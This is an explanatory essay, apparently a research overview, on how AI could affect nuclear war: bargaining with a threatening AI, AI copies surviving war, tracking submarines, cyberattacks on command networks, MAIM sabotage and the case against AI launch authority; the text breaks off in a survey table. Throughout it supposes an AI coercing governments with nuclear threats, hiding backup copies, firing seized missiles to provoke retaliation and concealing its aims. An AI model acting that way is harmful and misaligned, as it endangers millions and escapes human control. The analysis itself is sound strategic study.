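In the example, people facing nuclear losses would rather give up everything than fight. Real governments might still refuse to give in, because they would not know whether the AI meant its threat. Suppose people hold half the prize and the AI demands all of it. Refusing leaves them with −0.5 if the AI attacks and 0.5 if it was bluffing, so they should refuse if they think an attack is less than 50% likely. The AI might well be bluffing if the same war would destroy its data centres.

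Giving in could also make the next demand larger, since the AI could use what it gained to become stronger. States sometimes fight wars they expect to lose to show that they are hard to subdue. Fearon mentions Finland's war against the Soviet Union as a possible case. A government might resist an AI's first demand for the same reason, even if the demand were small.

An AI that controlled a state's missiles could threaten both that state and another country with one arsenal. If it fired American missiles at Russia, for example, Russian leaders might believe that the United States had attacked and retaliate against American cities. The AI itself might lose very little if it had copies elsewhere. But both governments would have a strong reason to warn each other, and the country that owned the missiles could try to disconnect or disable them. The AI's influence would depend on preventing this,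 which would be harder once it had revealed itself by making a demand.

### What could an AI lose?

An AI might survive a war through backup copies. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagined an AI that hides thousands of them on insecure computers around the world. Governments would find it very hard to delete them all. But running a copy of a large AI system takes specialised chips, a lot of electricity, cooling and people to repair the equipment. Chips eventually fail, and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. Even if many copies survived a major nuclear war, there could be almost nowhere to run them.

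How much the AI would lose depends on its goals. An AI that wanted to do research for centuries could lose nearly everything in such a war, while one that cared only about the survival of a single copy might lose little. One that wanted to complete a task this week would lose nothing if it finished before the retaliation arrived. The AI's potential losses could also shrink over time. If robots learned to run power stations and make chips in places that no government could reach, people would have much less to threaten.

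The threat must also be believable. As Goldstein points out, data centres may be in cities, so a nuclear strike on them could kill many of the people it was meant to protect. A threat to cut the power or use conventional weapons is easier to believe because it would be less destructive. People would also have to persuade the AI that they would spare the data centres if it kept the peace. If it expected them to switch it off either way, it would have nothing to lose by fighting.

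Goldstein suggests that AI systems would have more to lose in a conflict if they could trade with people, backed by property and contract rights. This could work for a system that wanted long-term access to resources. But those resources could help it prepare for war, and a system that cared only about its task might not value trade once it had what it needed.

### Is an AI one bargainer?

The model treats each side as one decision-maker with fixed aims, but an AI side might consist of thousands of copies, or of systems from rival companies with different goals. Goldstein answers that AI systems would not need a government to fight. They could vote online, pool money in digital currencies and use cyberattacks to punish systems that stopped cooperating. Even poorly coordinated systems could fight something like a guerrilla war.

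This explains how AI systems could fight, but not how they could keep a peace. A group that can fight without a leader may have nobody who can sign an agreement for the whole group. Goldstein also suggests building AI systems with very different designs so that they find it harder to unite against people, but those differences would also make it harder for them to agree to one settlement.

An AI's aims may not be fixed either. Developers can retrain it, and a sufficiently capable system might change its own goals to gain an advantage. Threats against data centres would no longer work if it stopped caring about them, and its own threats would become more believable if it came to want revenge. The AI would then partly choose the losses and the value of harm in the example.

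Designers could use this flexibility to make conflict safer. Clifton describes a proposal called a surrogate goal, which would make an AI respond to a harmless threat, such as a threat to simulate clouds, as strongly as it responds to threats against what its overseers value. A blackmailer could then make the harmless threat instead, and much less would be lost if the blackmailer carried it out. The method wouldn't help if an AI threatened people, because people can't redesign what they value.

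Humanity doesn't bargain as a unit either. A government might make a separate deal with the AI to gain an advantage over its rivals, and a leader might accept a war whose harms fall on other people. Fearon considered such causes very important but left them out to study states that act as a unit. The bargaining model can show what would make peace harder to reach, but it can't predict the decisions of a particular AI.

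### How many people could die?

How much damage an AI could do depends on which weapons it could use. Nuclear weapons can make a war less likely and still increase the expected losses. If people's losses from a war rose from 0.2 to 0.9, the war would have to be 4.5 times less likely to keep the expected loss the same.

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, since updated, that nine countries had about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. Russia had 5,420, the United States 5,042, China 620, France 370, the United Kingdom 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and most of the rest were awaiting dismantling.

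Only a fraction of the world's nuclear warheads are ready to fire. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts 4,012 warheads deployed with operational forces, of which 2,100–2,200 are on high alert. Kristensen and colleagues say the weapons on alert belong to the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France. China, India and Pakistan are thought to store most or all of their warheads separately from their missiles, so an AI that broke into a command network would still need people to fit the warheads to the missiles.

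In 2022, researchers combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate deaths from several possible nuclear wars. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years and cause crops to fail. The first three rows of the table describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last row describes a war that includes attacks on the United States, Russia, China and several US allies. A kiloton is the explosive power of a thousand tonnes of TNT.

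| Warheads on cities | Power of each | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 500 | 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The famine figures assume that international food trade stops and that people eat half the grain that now feeds livestock. Researchers who assumed continued trade and rapid adaptation found that many of the deaths might be avoidable. The largest war scenario also uses more warheads than all countries now have deployed. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, suggests 2,000 warheads for a large war. It describes a country using about half its arsenal as more likely than using all of it.

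The biggest scientific uncertainty is how much soot would form and how high it would rise. Modern cities may burn differently from cities in the Second World War, and rain may remove some soot before it reaches the upper atmosphere. One rough calculation puts famine deaths anywhere from a seventh of the direct deaths to almost ten times that number, depending on which soot estimates it uses. The National Academies did no modelling of their own and left out radioactive fallout, so their caution is not evidence that the effects would be mild.

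Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at US nuclear weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their work. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle how much soot a burning city produces. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027. Even without severe cooling or famine, an attack on cities could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people directly.

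Some scientists argue that the severe cooling caused by a nuclear attack would deter a first strike, because the attacker's own people would starve even if nobody retaliated. They call this "self-assured destruction". The threat of famine would not deter an AI in the same way, because software doesn't need food. Famine would matter to the AI only if it cared about people or still needed them to run the power stations and repair the chips.

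### Why extinction is harder to reach

About a billion people would survive even the worst case in the table. In the 2022 models, Australia could still feed itself after the largest war, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. Both might receive large numbers of refugees, however.

In Scientific American, RAND's Michael Vermeer gave several reasons why even an AI that fired every warhead would probably not kill everyone. People are too numerous and widely spread for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. He added that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

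Critics of RAND's conclusion reply that an AI would not have to kill everyone at once. If a nuclear war destroyed the governments and armies that could resist the AI, it could hunt for the survivors over centuries. But the AI would have to keep its own machines running throughout, and it would need other weapons or machines to kill the survivors because it would have used most of its nuclear weapons.

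## What do AI-enabled conventional and future weapons add to the danger?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A state that expected to lose this ability would have a reason to launch its weapons early. Even with no role in launch decisions, AI could weaken a state's ability to retaliate by helping an attacker find hidden weapons, shoot down missiles or disable the networks that carry orders. AI could also help create other dangerous weapons, or make them cheap enough for a small group or an AI system to obtain.

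### How many launchers have to survive?

Suppose a state has 100 launchers, each with one single-warhead missile, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is the chance of destroying one, raised to the 100th power.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance of destroying all 100 |
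|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

An attacker's chance of destroying every launcher depends mostly on the last few percentage points of its chance of destroying each one, and those are the hardest to gain. The defender can also build more launchers. If it had 200, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each would destroy them all only 13% of the time.

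People have long disagreed about whether ten surviving launchers are enough to deter an attack, a dispute that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed on the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026. Most academics think ten warheads on cities would be a disaster that no gain could justify. US policy has long followed damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is so much better than losing 20 that being able to destroy most of an enemy's weapons is worthwhile. A government that takes this view could find AI-assisted attacks tempting well before such attacks could destroy every launcher.

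### Attacks on shared communications

The calculation assumes that destroying one launcher makes it no easier to destroy the next. This assumption would be wrong if the attacker could disable something the launchers share. Suppose all 100 receive their orders over a single network, and a cyberattack has a 90% chance of shutting it down. On average, ten launchers can still receive an order to fire, the same as in the first row of the table. But the chance that no launcher can receive one is now 90% instead of 1 in 38,000, because they all lose contact together or not at all.

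Backup networks reduce this danger. Suppose any one of three networks could carry the order, and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of shutting down each. The attacker would then shut down all three 73% of the time. With ten networks, the chance of shutting down all of them would fall to 35%. Extra networks help much less if they run the same software, since one flaw could then disable them all.

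Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems, and the hardest to assess. Malware could cut the links between command bunkers and the weapons, even if the bunkers themselves could not be destroyed. Some lie 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit, so better tracking would not help much against them. But the attacker could not test the malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the other side might mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack.

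Cutting the links would also work only temporarily, as Fearon points out in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The attacker would have to find and destroy the weapons before engineers restored contact. Some states have also prepared for a permanent loss of contact. A British submarine commander who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country opens a letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation. The Soviet Perimeter system had a similar purpose.

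### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. They can stay underwater for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar doesn't work through seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, but modern submarines are very quiet and the ocean is full of noise from commercial ships. Nuclear submarines have such trouble detecting one another that they sometimes collide. One submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so an attacker could not risk missing even one submarine.

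AI might find submarines by combining many faint signals. A steel hull slightly disturbs the local magnetic field, and a moving submarine can leave a wake on the surface that radar satellites may detect. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes large fleets of such satellites, and others that use pulses of light and could detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Satellites would reveal a submarine's position only temporarily, so underwater drones would then have to follow it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the less ambitious method of placing sensors in narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom.

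From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through those waters to reach the open Atlantic. But the United States never came close to being able to destroy all Soviet nuclear weapons at once. A navy today could resist tracking by jamming the sensors, sabotaging the drones, or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Tom Stefanick, a researcher cited by Winter-Levy, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

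Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting, and move at night or under cloud cover. Finding these trucks is a better task for AI, because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China's military parades provide pictures of launchers for training software. The software also wouldn't need to find a launcher's exact position. In most public models of an attack on these launchers, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so a smaller search area means fewer warheads.

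The defences against this are fairly simple. A state can cover roads with netting, build decoys and make its launchers drive faster. In a crisis, it could attack the satellites. Most of these measures require no advanced technology, so a state that is behind in AI could still use them.

### Missile defence and the price of interceptors

An attacker that could shoot down the surviving missiles would not need a perfect first strike. If it had a 90% chance of destroying each launcher and a 90% chance of intercepting each remaining missile, each missile would have a 1% chance of getting through. The chance that none of the 100 got through would be 37%, the same as for a 99% effective strike without missile defence.

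Existing defences are far from this good. A system protecting the United States has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch from Russia or China, track missiles that travel at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. It must also distinguish warheads from decoys, which cost much less than interceptors. AI could help tell them apart, but it would have to learn from rivals' missile tests, and rivals could stage those tests to mislead it. Winter-Levy cited a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a US system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

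Pimpale is more pessimistic about deterrence because AI could change these costs. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can win by building more. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. A state far ahead in AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit and the satellites to find submarines and launchers.

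The financial evidence in the article supports a smaller reduction. At two space companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research, development and administration account for roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the $10 million interceptor would still cost three to five times as much as the missile. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale thinks this is possible, partly because design and testing account for most of the cost of some components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. But the argument assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If AI made missiles cheaper to the same degree, building more of them would still defeat the defence.

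### Would countermeasures preserve retaliation?

Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would end nuclear deterrence, because a disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right at once and nobody could rehearse it. An AI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would depend on guesses about the enemy's secrets. Some of the enemy's moves may also be impossible to predict, for instance if a general chooses by privately flipping a coin. A state that feared for its missiles could hide nuclear weapons in the sea or in space, or smuggle them into the attacker's country. A colleague suggested to Fearon that if missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

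Relying on AI would also mean that a single flaw could make many of the attacker's strikes fail together. Suppose the attacker's tracking system gives it a 99.9% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and so about a 90% chance of destroying them all. If there is a 10% chance that the defender has found a way to fool the system, the chance of destroying them all falls to about 81%, and dozens may survive if the deception works. The attacker could not find out beforehand whether the system could be fooled. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons.

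Winter-Levy and Lalwani largely agree with Fearon that the ability to retaliate will survive, but they worry about the transition. If AI improves within months and a rival takes years to respond, the rival could be vulnerable in the meantime without knowing it. Other states would notice if a state filled the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defence, but they might not notice if it used better software to analyse data it already collected.

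Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair objection to anyone who is certain that deterrence will survive, but it doesn't show that deterrence will fail. Fearon's coin-flip example is hard to rebut, because no amount of intelligence can replace information that the attacker doesn't have. But he concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's officers and leaders.

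Even successful countermeasures can be dangerous. Winter-Levy's examples are launchers that have more accidents because they drive faster, and junior commanders who receive authority to fire in case an enemy cuts them off. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are less confident that they could retaliate. Johnson (2020), a scholar of nuclear strategy, considered the premature adoption of unreliable AI the most pressing risk to nuclear security. According to Shanahan, AI that reliably located submarines could weaken a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate, even if the AI could never find them all. War on the Rocks notes that AI may also help states protect their nuclear forces, which could strengthen that confidence.

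### Drones and faster conventional wars

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. An enemy can jam the radio link between a small drone and its pilot, but a drone that recognises its target by itself doesn't need the link. Autonomy also lets a few people operate hundreds of drones at once, and the drones can coordinate so that some distract the air defences while others get through.

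AI-enabled weapons can threaten nuclear forces without being nuclear themselves. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked air bases that housed long-range bombers. Similar attacks could destroy missile trucks, radars or communications stations. In *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, Johnson warns that drone swarms could create "use-them-or-lose-them" situations, in which a state fires its nuclear weapons because it expects to lose them otherwise.

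Leaders may also find a drone attack easier to order than a nuclear strike, because it would kill far fewer people and leave no fallout. Pimpale makes a similar argument about very accurate nuclear weapons with low explosive power, which might destroy an enemy's nuclear forces while killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions. The nuclear taboo might restrain leaders less if they expected fewer deaths.

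Another danger is speed. Targeting systems such as Maven already help militaries choose targets faster. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated systems respond to each other and cause serious harm before people can intervene. Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* opens with a fictional example in which, according to a review by the Arms Control Association, the United States and China fight a nuclear war in under two hours, millions of people die, and nobody can explain afterwards what happened.

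A conventional flash war would not become nuclear by itself if people still controlled the nuclear weapons. But leaders who expected to lose a conventional war within hours might weaken that control in advance by planning to launch on warning or by letting lower-ranking commanders decide whether to launch.

Fearon expects AI to have some calming effects on conventional war. Better surveillance and targeting probably help defenders more than attackers, because attackers expose themselves when they cross open ground. If both sides fear that the other has hacked their systems, neither can be confident that a complicated attack will work. He calls this a mild force for peace, but it would disappear if only one side could find and remove the other's malware.

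### Weapons that AI could help create

AI could also affect non-nuclear weapons. Some already exist and could become easier to obtain, while others are speculative.

| Weapon | How near it is | What AI could add | What would still be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapons | In use | Finding flaws and attacking many networks at once | Reaching isolated networks and staying undetected |
| Small drones | In use, with growing autonomy | Navigation without a pilot, coordination in large numbers | Range, payload and supply |
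| Chemical weapons | Known agents exist, and new ones are plausible | Expertise | Production and delivery |
| Biological weapons | Known agents exist, but ones that target particular groups are speculative | Expertise | Production, delivery and control of the spread |
| Space weapons | Anti-satellite weapons exist, but vast fleets of interceptors do not | Cheaper design and manufacture | Launching enough of them, and telling warheads from decoys |
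| Nuclear warheads | Nine states have them | Some design expertise | Obtaining uranium or plutonium |
| Unknown inventions | Speculative | The idea itself | Testing and manufacture |

Nuclear warheads are the hardest known weapons for a newcomer to obtain, because their uranium or plutonium usually comes from large plants that inspectors and satellites can detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that inspectors concentrate on this material because the final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. AI could replace some of the experts a weapons programme needs, but the programme would still have to obtain the material.

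Allison and Herzog think that detection of secret nuclear programmes is still ahead of concealment. Their model gives detection a starting score of 50 and concealment 20, though these numbers are only illustrative. They worry that commercial AI will quickly help secret programmes, while inspection tends to improve in bursts after a failure. For example, inspectors gained broader powers only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. Other researchers doubt that states would find it easy to use AI in a nuclear programme, because many struggled to absorb earlier technologies.

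Software has no comparable bottleneck. Anyone who develops or steals a cyberweapon can copy it at almost no cost and send it anywhere. Small drones require physical parts, but many of these are ordinary commercial products. Chemical and biological weapons require laboratories and practical skill, but not the industrial plants needed to make nuclear material.

An AI agent could use a cyberweapon without human help. It would probably have to hire or deceive people, or control robots, to use drones or biological agents, but it would not need launch codes or a crew trained to check orders. A small group could also buy or make some of these weapons more easily than it could seize a warhead from a guarded site and get past its locks.

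Cheap weapons may also be harder to deter. States have had reasons not to use biological weapons, because an enemy might retaliate and the disease might spread to their own people. A group that wanted mass death might not care about either risk, and an AI cannot catch the disease. Fearon is more worried about individuals and small groups with such weapons than about a state that uses AI to conquer a nuclear power. He argues that if anyone could make and release a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. However, producing and delivering an agent on a large scale has been a separate obstacle, and authorities can detect that work more easily. AI may also help researchers develop vaccines and treatments.

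Fearon's more reassuring argument about nuclear deterrence concerns states that use AI as a tool. He said he had no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own, so his argument does not settle what an AI with its own goals would do.

### A rival's superintelligence as a cause of war

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that superintelligence could speed up every kind of military invention. Some inventions would give a state a large advantage but leave its rivals able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Others might prevent that retaliation and give the state what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly". A government that expected a rival to achieve this might start a preventive war.

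The answer from Hendrycks and colleagues is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project, because they would be in danger whether it succeeded or lost control of its AI. They could secretly disrupt the training, launch cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. The researchers believe the leading AI powers are already in this situation. To make it more stable, they want states to build data centres far from cities, let rivals learn more about what happens inside them, and explain in advance how they would escalate.

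One weakness of the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that has already happened, while under MAIM a state has to act before the danger exists. The state's evidence would probably be uncertain, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are often inaccurate, as Rendall and colleagues point out. The sabotage would also have to come early because, as Pimpale notes, attacks on the leading state's data centres or researchers may be too late once it has trained sufficiently capable systems.

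The mildest forms of sabotage might fail, and the most effective ones might start a nuclear war. Suppose a government fears that a rival's AI project will let the rival dominate it, which it considers as bad as nuclear war. Suppose also that bombing the data centres would have a 50% chance of stopping the project and, independently, a 10% chance of causing a nuclear war. The government should then attack only if it thinks the project has more than about an 18% chance of giving the rival dominance.

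The decision therefore depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks the other's AI would be. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power. If Fearon is right, this fear is exaggerated, because China could still threaten nuclear retaliation. The United States and South Korea, for example, together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but have been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

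Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's harmless-looking computer research. When the United States alone had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union, although it had reason to expect that its monopoly would end.

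They don't find this fully reassuring, because the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A conflict could also begin over Taiwan. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States already dispute its status.

Rendall and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would make such a war more likely and leave less time to learn how to control the AI. They see little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but think it may feel forced to if Americans insist that a race is under way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of racing, argued in 2024 that a clear lead would let the United States slow down when necessary to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan seems to depend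 on China not attacking before the United States reaches superintelligence. Like MAIM, the restraint they prefer is difficult because neither government can easily tell how far the other's AI has advanced.

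## What are the arguments for keeping AI out of nuclear decisions, and how good are the replies?

Keeping AI out of nuclear decisions can mean three bans. The narrowest would deny AI the authority to launch. A broader one would also stop it from advising leaders and choosing targets. The widest would remove it from the whole nuclear command system (NC3), including warning sensors and cyber defence. Very few scholars want to automate the launch decision, as the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop*, so most of the disagreement is about the two broader bans. Five arguments come up repeatedly, and they don't all support the same ban.

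### An error could not be undone

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch, and an automated system could fire one before anyone noticed that it had made a mistake. This is an argument for requiring a person who can stop and check before a launch.

But a launch that a president orders by mistake is just as irreversible. A failure to retaliate is also irreversible if the attack destroys the means of retaliating. Irreversibility is a reason to avoid mistakes, but it doesn't by itself favour people over machines.

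A state has reason to wait if launching on a false alarm would do much more harm than waiting during a real attack. Suppose that launching on a false alarm would do 100 units of harm, and that waiting during a real attack would do 5 units of extra harm because the state would lose some of its missiles. Launching is then better only if the chance of a real attack exceeds 100/105, or about 95%. If waiting also did 100 units of extra harm, the threshold would fall to 50%. A state with missiles safe at sea can therefore wait until it is nearly certain. This is a good argument against any arrangement that fires quickly on a warning, but it applies to a hurried president as much as to software. It applies less to Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, which waited for nuclear explosions.

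### Nobody can test it on a real nuclear war

A government should know how often a system fails before giving it launch authority. It can't know this for nuclear war, because no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought one.

One reply is that nobody has tested presidents either. Each one takes office without having faced a nuclear attack, and leaves after a few years. Developers could put an AI through a million simulated crises and then install an exact copy of the version that passed. If it got through 30,000 crises without an error, they could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such crises.

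That confidence would apply only to crises like the simulated ones. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a Soviet program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it mainly data that confirmed their existing suspicions, and its biased results contributed to a war scare in 1983. More test runs would not have exposed the problem, because the same officials would have chosen the test data. Human leaders are also untested in nuclear war, but there is a long record of how people behave when frightened, tired or proud, and governments have some experience of compensating for it.

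The argument is strongest for judging whether an enemy intends to start a war, and much weaker for recognising rocket plumes, because developers have real recordings of them.

### People have refused to act on machine warnings

Nathan Orlando's article "Salvific User Error", in *Survival* (2026), defends human hesitation. According to RTVI's summary, Orlando argues that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reconsider, and that all three depend on people. Orlando credits doubt, fear and caution, which may look like defects in a decision-maker, with keeping deterrence stable. In Orlando's view, AI has no moral restraint or intuitive grasp of the consequences, so it should be allowed to analyse data and make systems more reliable but never to decide on a launch.

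An older idea gives the theory some support. *Waltzing into uncertainty* describes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's view that nuclear weapons make states cautious. If that caution comes from leaders' fear of destruction, a machine with nothing to lose might not share it.

The history of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes four decades in which arms control scholars concluded from Stanislav Petrov's case that human judgement prevented a nuclear war. But all the known alarms were false. A machine that dismissed every alarm would have had the same perfect record as Petrov, so the cases can't show that people are good at telling false alarms from real ones. There is also a selection effect, because few historians would have survived to study an alarm that led to a large nuclear war.

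People also don't always hesitate. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that human operators were in the loop during the Patriot accidents of 2003. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2025), a newspaper for the US military, says AI could not replicate President Kennedy's restraint in the Cuban missile crisis. But a president facing a missile warning would not have the thirteen days and room full of advisers that Kennedy had.

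People can object for reasons that a system's designers did not foresee. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because of what he believed about American strategy, which his satellites did not measure. This kind of judgement needs time and separate sources of information, so a person with 30 seconds and a single screen would add little protection.

### A person must bear responsibility

Someone should have to answer for a decision that could kill millions of people, and nobody knows how to hold a machine accountable. Even supporters of AI in nuclear forces often accept this argument. Schwartz and Horowitz quote Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who expect AI to strengthen nuclear stability in many ways but still want "accountable humans" to decide on nuclear use.

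One reply is that automation doesn't remove responsibility. A president who switched on an automatic launcher would be responsible for what it did, much as the owner of a dam is responsible if it bursts. Also, keeping a person in charge doesn't guarantee accountability, since a large nuclear war might leave no court or electorate to judge the president.

But responsibility can also affect the decision itself. A leader who has to give the order has a reason to ask who fired, whether it was an accident and what will happen next. Leaders can't ask these questions when they approve an automatic response years in advance, because the attack is still hypothetical.

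This is also the only one of the five arguments that would still apply to a well-intentioned AI that never made mistakes. People who care only about the number of deaths would accept such an AI, but people who believe the victims are owed a human decision would not, and better engineering can't settle that disagreement. The second group should also worry about AI advice, because a president who can't question a recommendation is only formally responsible for the resulting decision.

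### Nobody can check the machine's motives

Launch authority would let an AI kill millions of people within an hour. Developers can't yet reliably determine what a very capable system would do with that power. The argument is that no such system should have launch authority until they can.

Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* adds that an AI's idea of winning might be alien to us, and that it might not understand the point of Reagan and Gorbachev's joint statement that nobody can win a nuclear war. But understanding it may not be enough, as the replays of Claude Mythos 5's attack showed.

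The best objection is that nobody can be sure what a president intends either. Voters and officials have often misjudged leaders, and some leaders have hidden their intentions for years. But a human leader has a body, usually a family, and a limited time in office, and needs other people to carry out orders. These facts give most leaders some reason to avoid nuclear war. An AI with copies elsewhere might have no such reason.

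The argument therefore holds for now, but it would no longer hold if researchers found a reliable way to verify an AI's aims. It doesn't apply to simple automation such as Perimeter, which had no aims of its own. For advanced AI, it applies to much more than launch authority, because a system with hidden aims could also do harm as an adviser or by controlling a network.

### The case for an American dead hand

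The best-known case for more automation starts from the fact that leaders have less and less time to decide. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons could strike before a president could respond. They quoted a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. Other cruise missiles fly low and are hard for radar to detect. If an enemy believed it could prevent retaliation, deterrence would fail.

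They considered three remedies that did not rely on AI:

- building forces that could survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains
- attacking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike
- placing American missiles close to rivals, so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate

The fourth option was an AI system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The system would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and order the launch.

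Lowther and McGiffin were more cautious than their title suggests. They wrote that AI had many failures, and that it could not learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program had learned the board game Go. They did not insist on the fourth option, and mainly complained that existing plans ignored the shortage of time. Within a month, O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

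Faster software can't respond to a missile that no sensor has detected, so the proposed system would help least against the weapons that are hardest to see. Against other weapons, six minutes leaves little time to confirm a warning with a second kind of sensor, whether a person or a machine is deciding. Perimeter waited for explosions, but this system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack, so a convincing false alarm could be enough to start a war.

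Their first remedy avoids this, because missiles that can survive an attack don't have to be fired within six minutes. The attack could still kill everyone who could give the order. A slower machine could guard against that by launching only after confirmed nuclear explosions and a long loss of contact with every possible successor. This is the most defensible form of a dead hand, but it would add little for a state whose submarine commanders have been given instructions in advance, as Britain's have.

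A rival can also make a dead hand seem less necessary. Lowther and McGiffin say that after the United States learned about Perimeter, it signalled through its nuclear doctrine that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership.

### Would automated threats be more believable?

A threat of nuclear retaliation can be hard to believe because carrying it out might be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. An automatic launcher could similarly commit a state to retaliating, and the state could use that commitment to support an invasion as well as to defend itself.

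Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments, with 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 in early 2024 and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. After answering questions, they read a second scenario in which Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Some read that the usual human controls applied, and others that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The MPs read both the human-control and AI versions, in random order.

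| Participants | Explicit threat compared with the vague one | Automated threat compared with the human-controlled one |
|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | Share expecting nuclear use if NATO defied Putin rose from 35% to 56%, and support for defying him fell from 54% to 45% | Estimated chance of nuclear use was 12 points higher, and 20% instead of 11% strongly opposed defying Putin |
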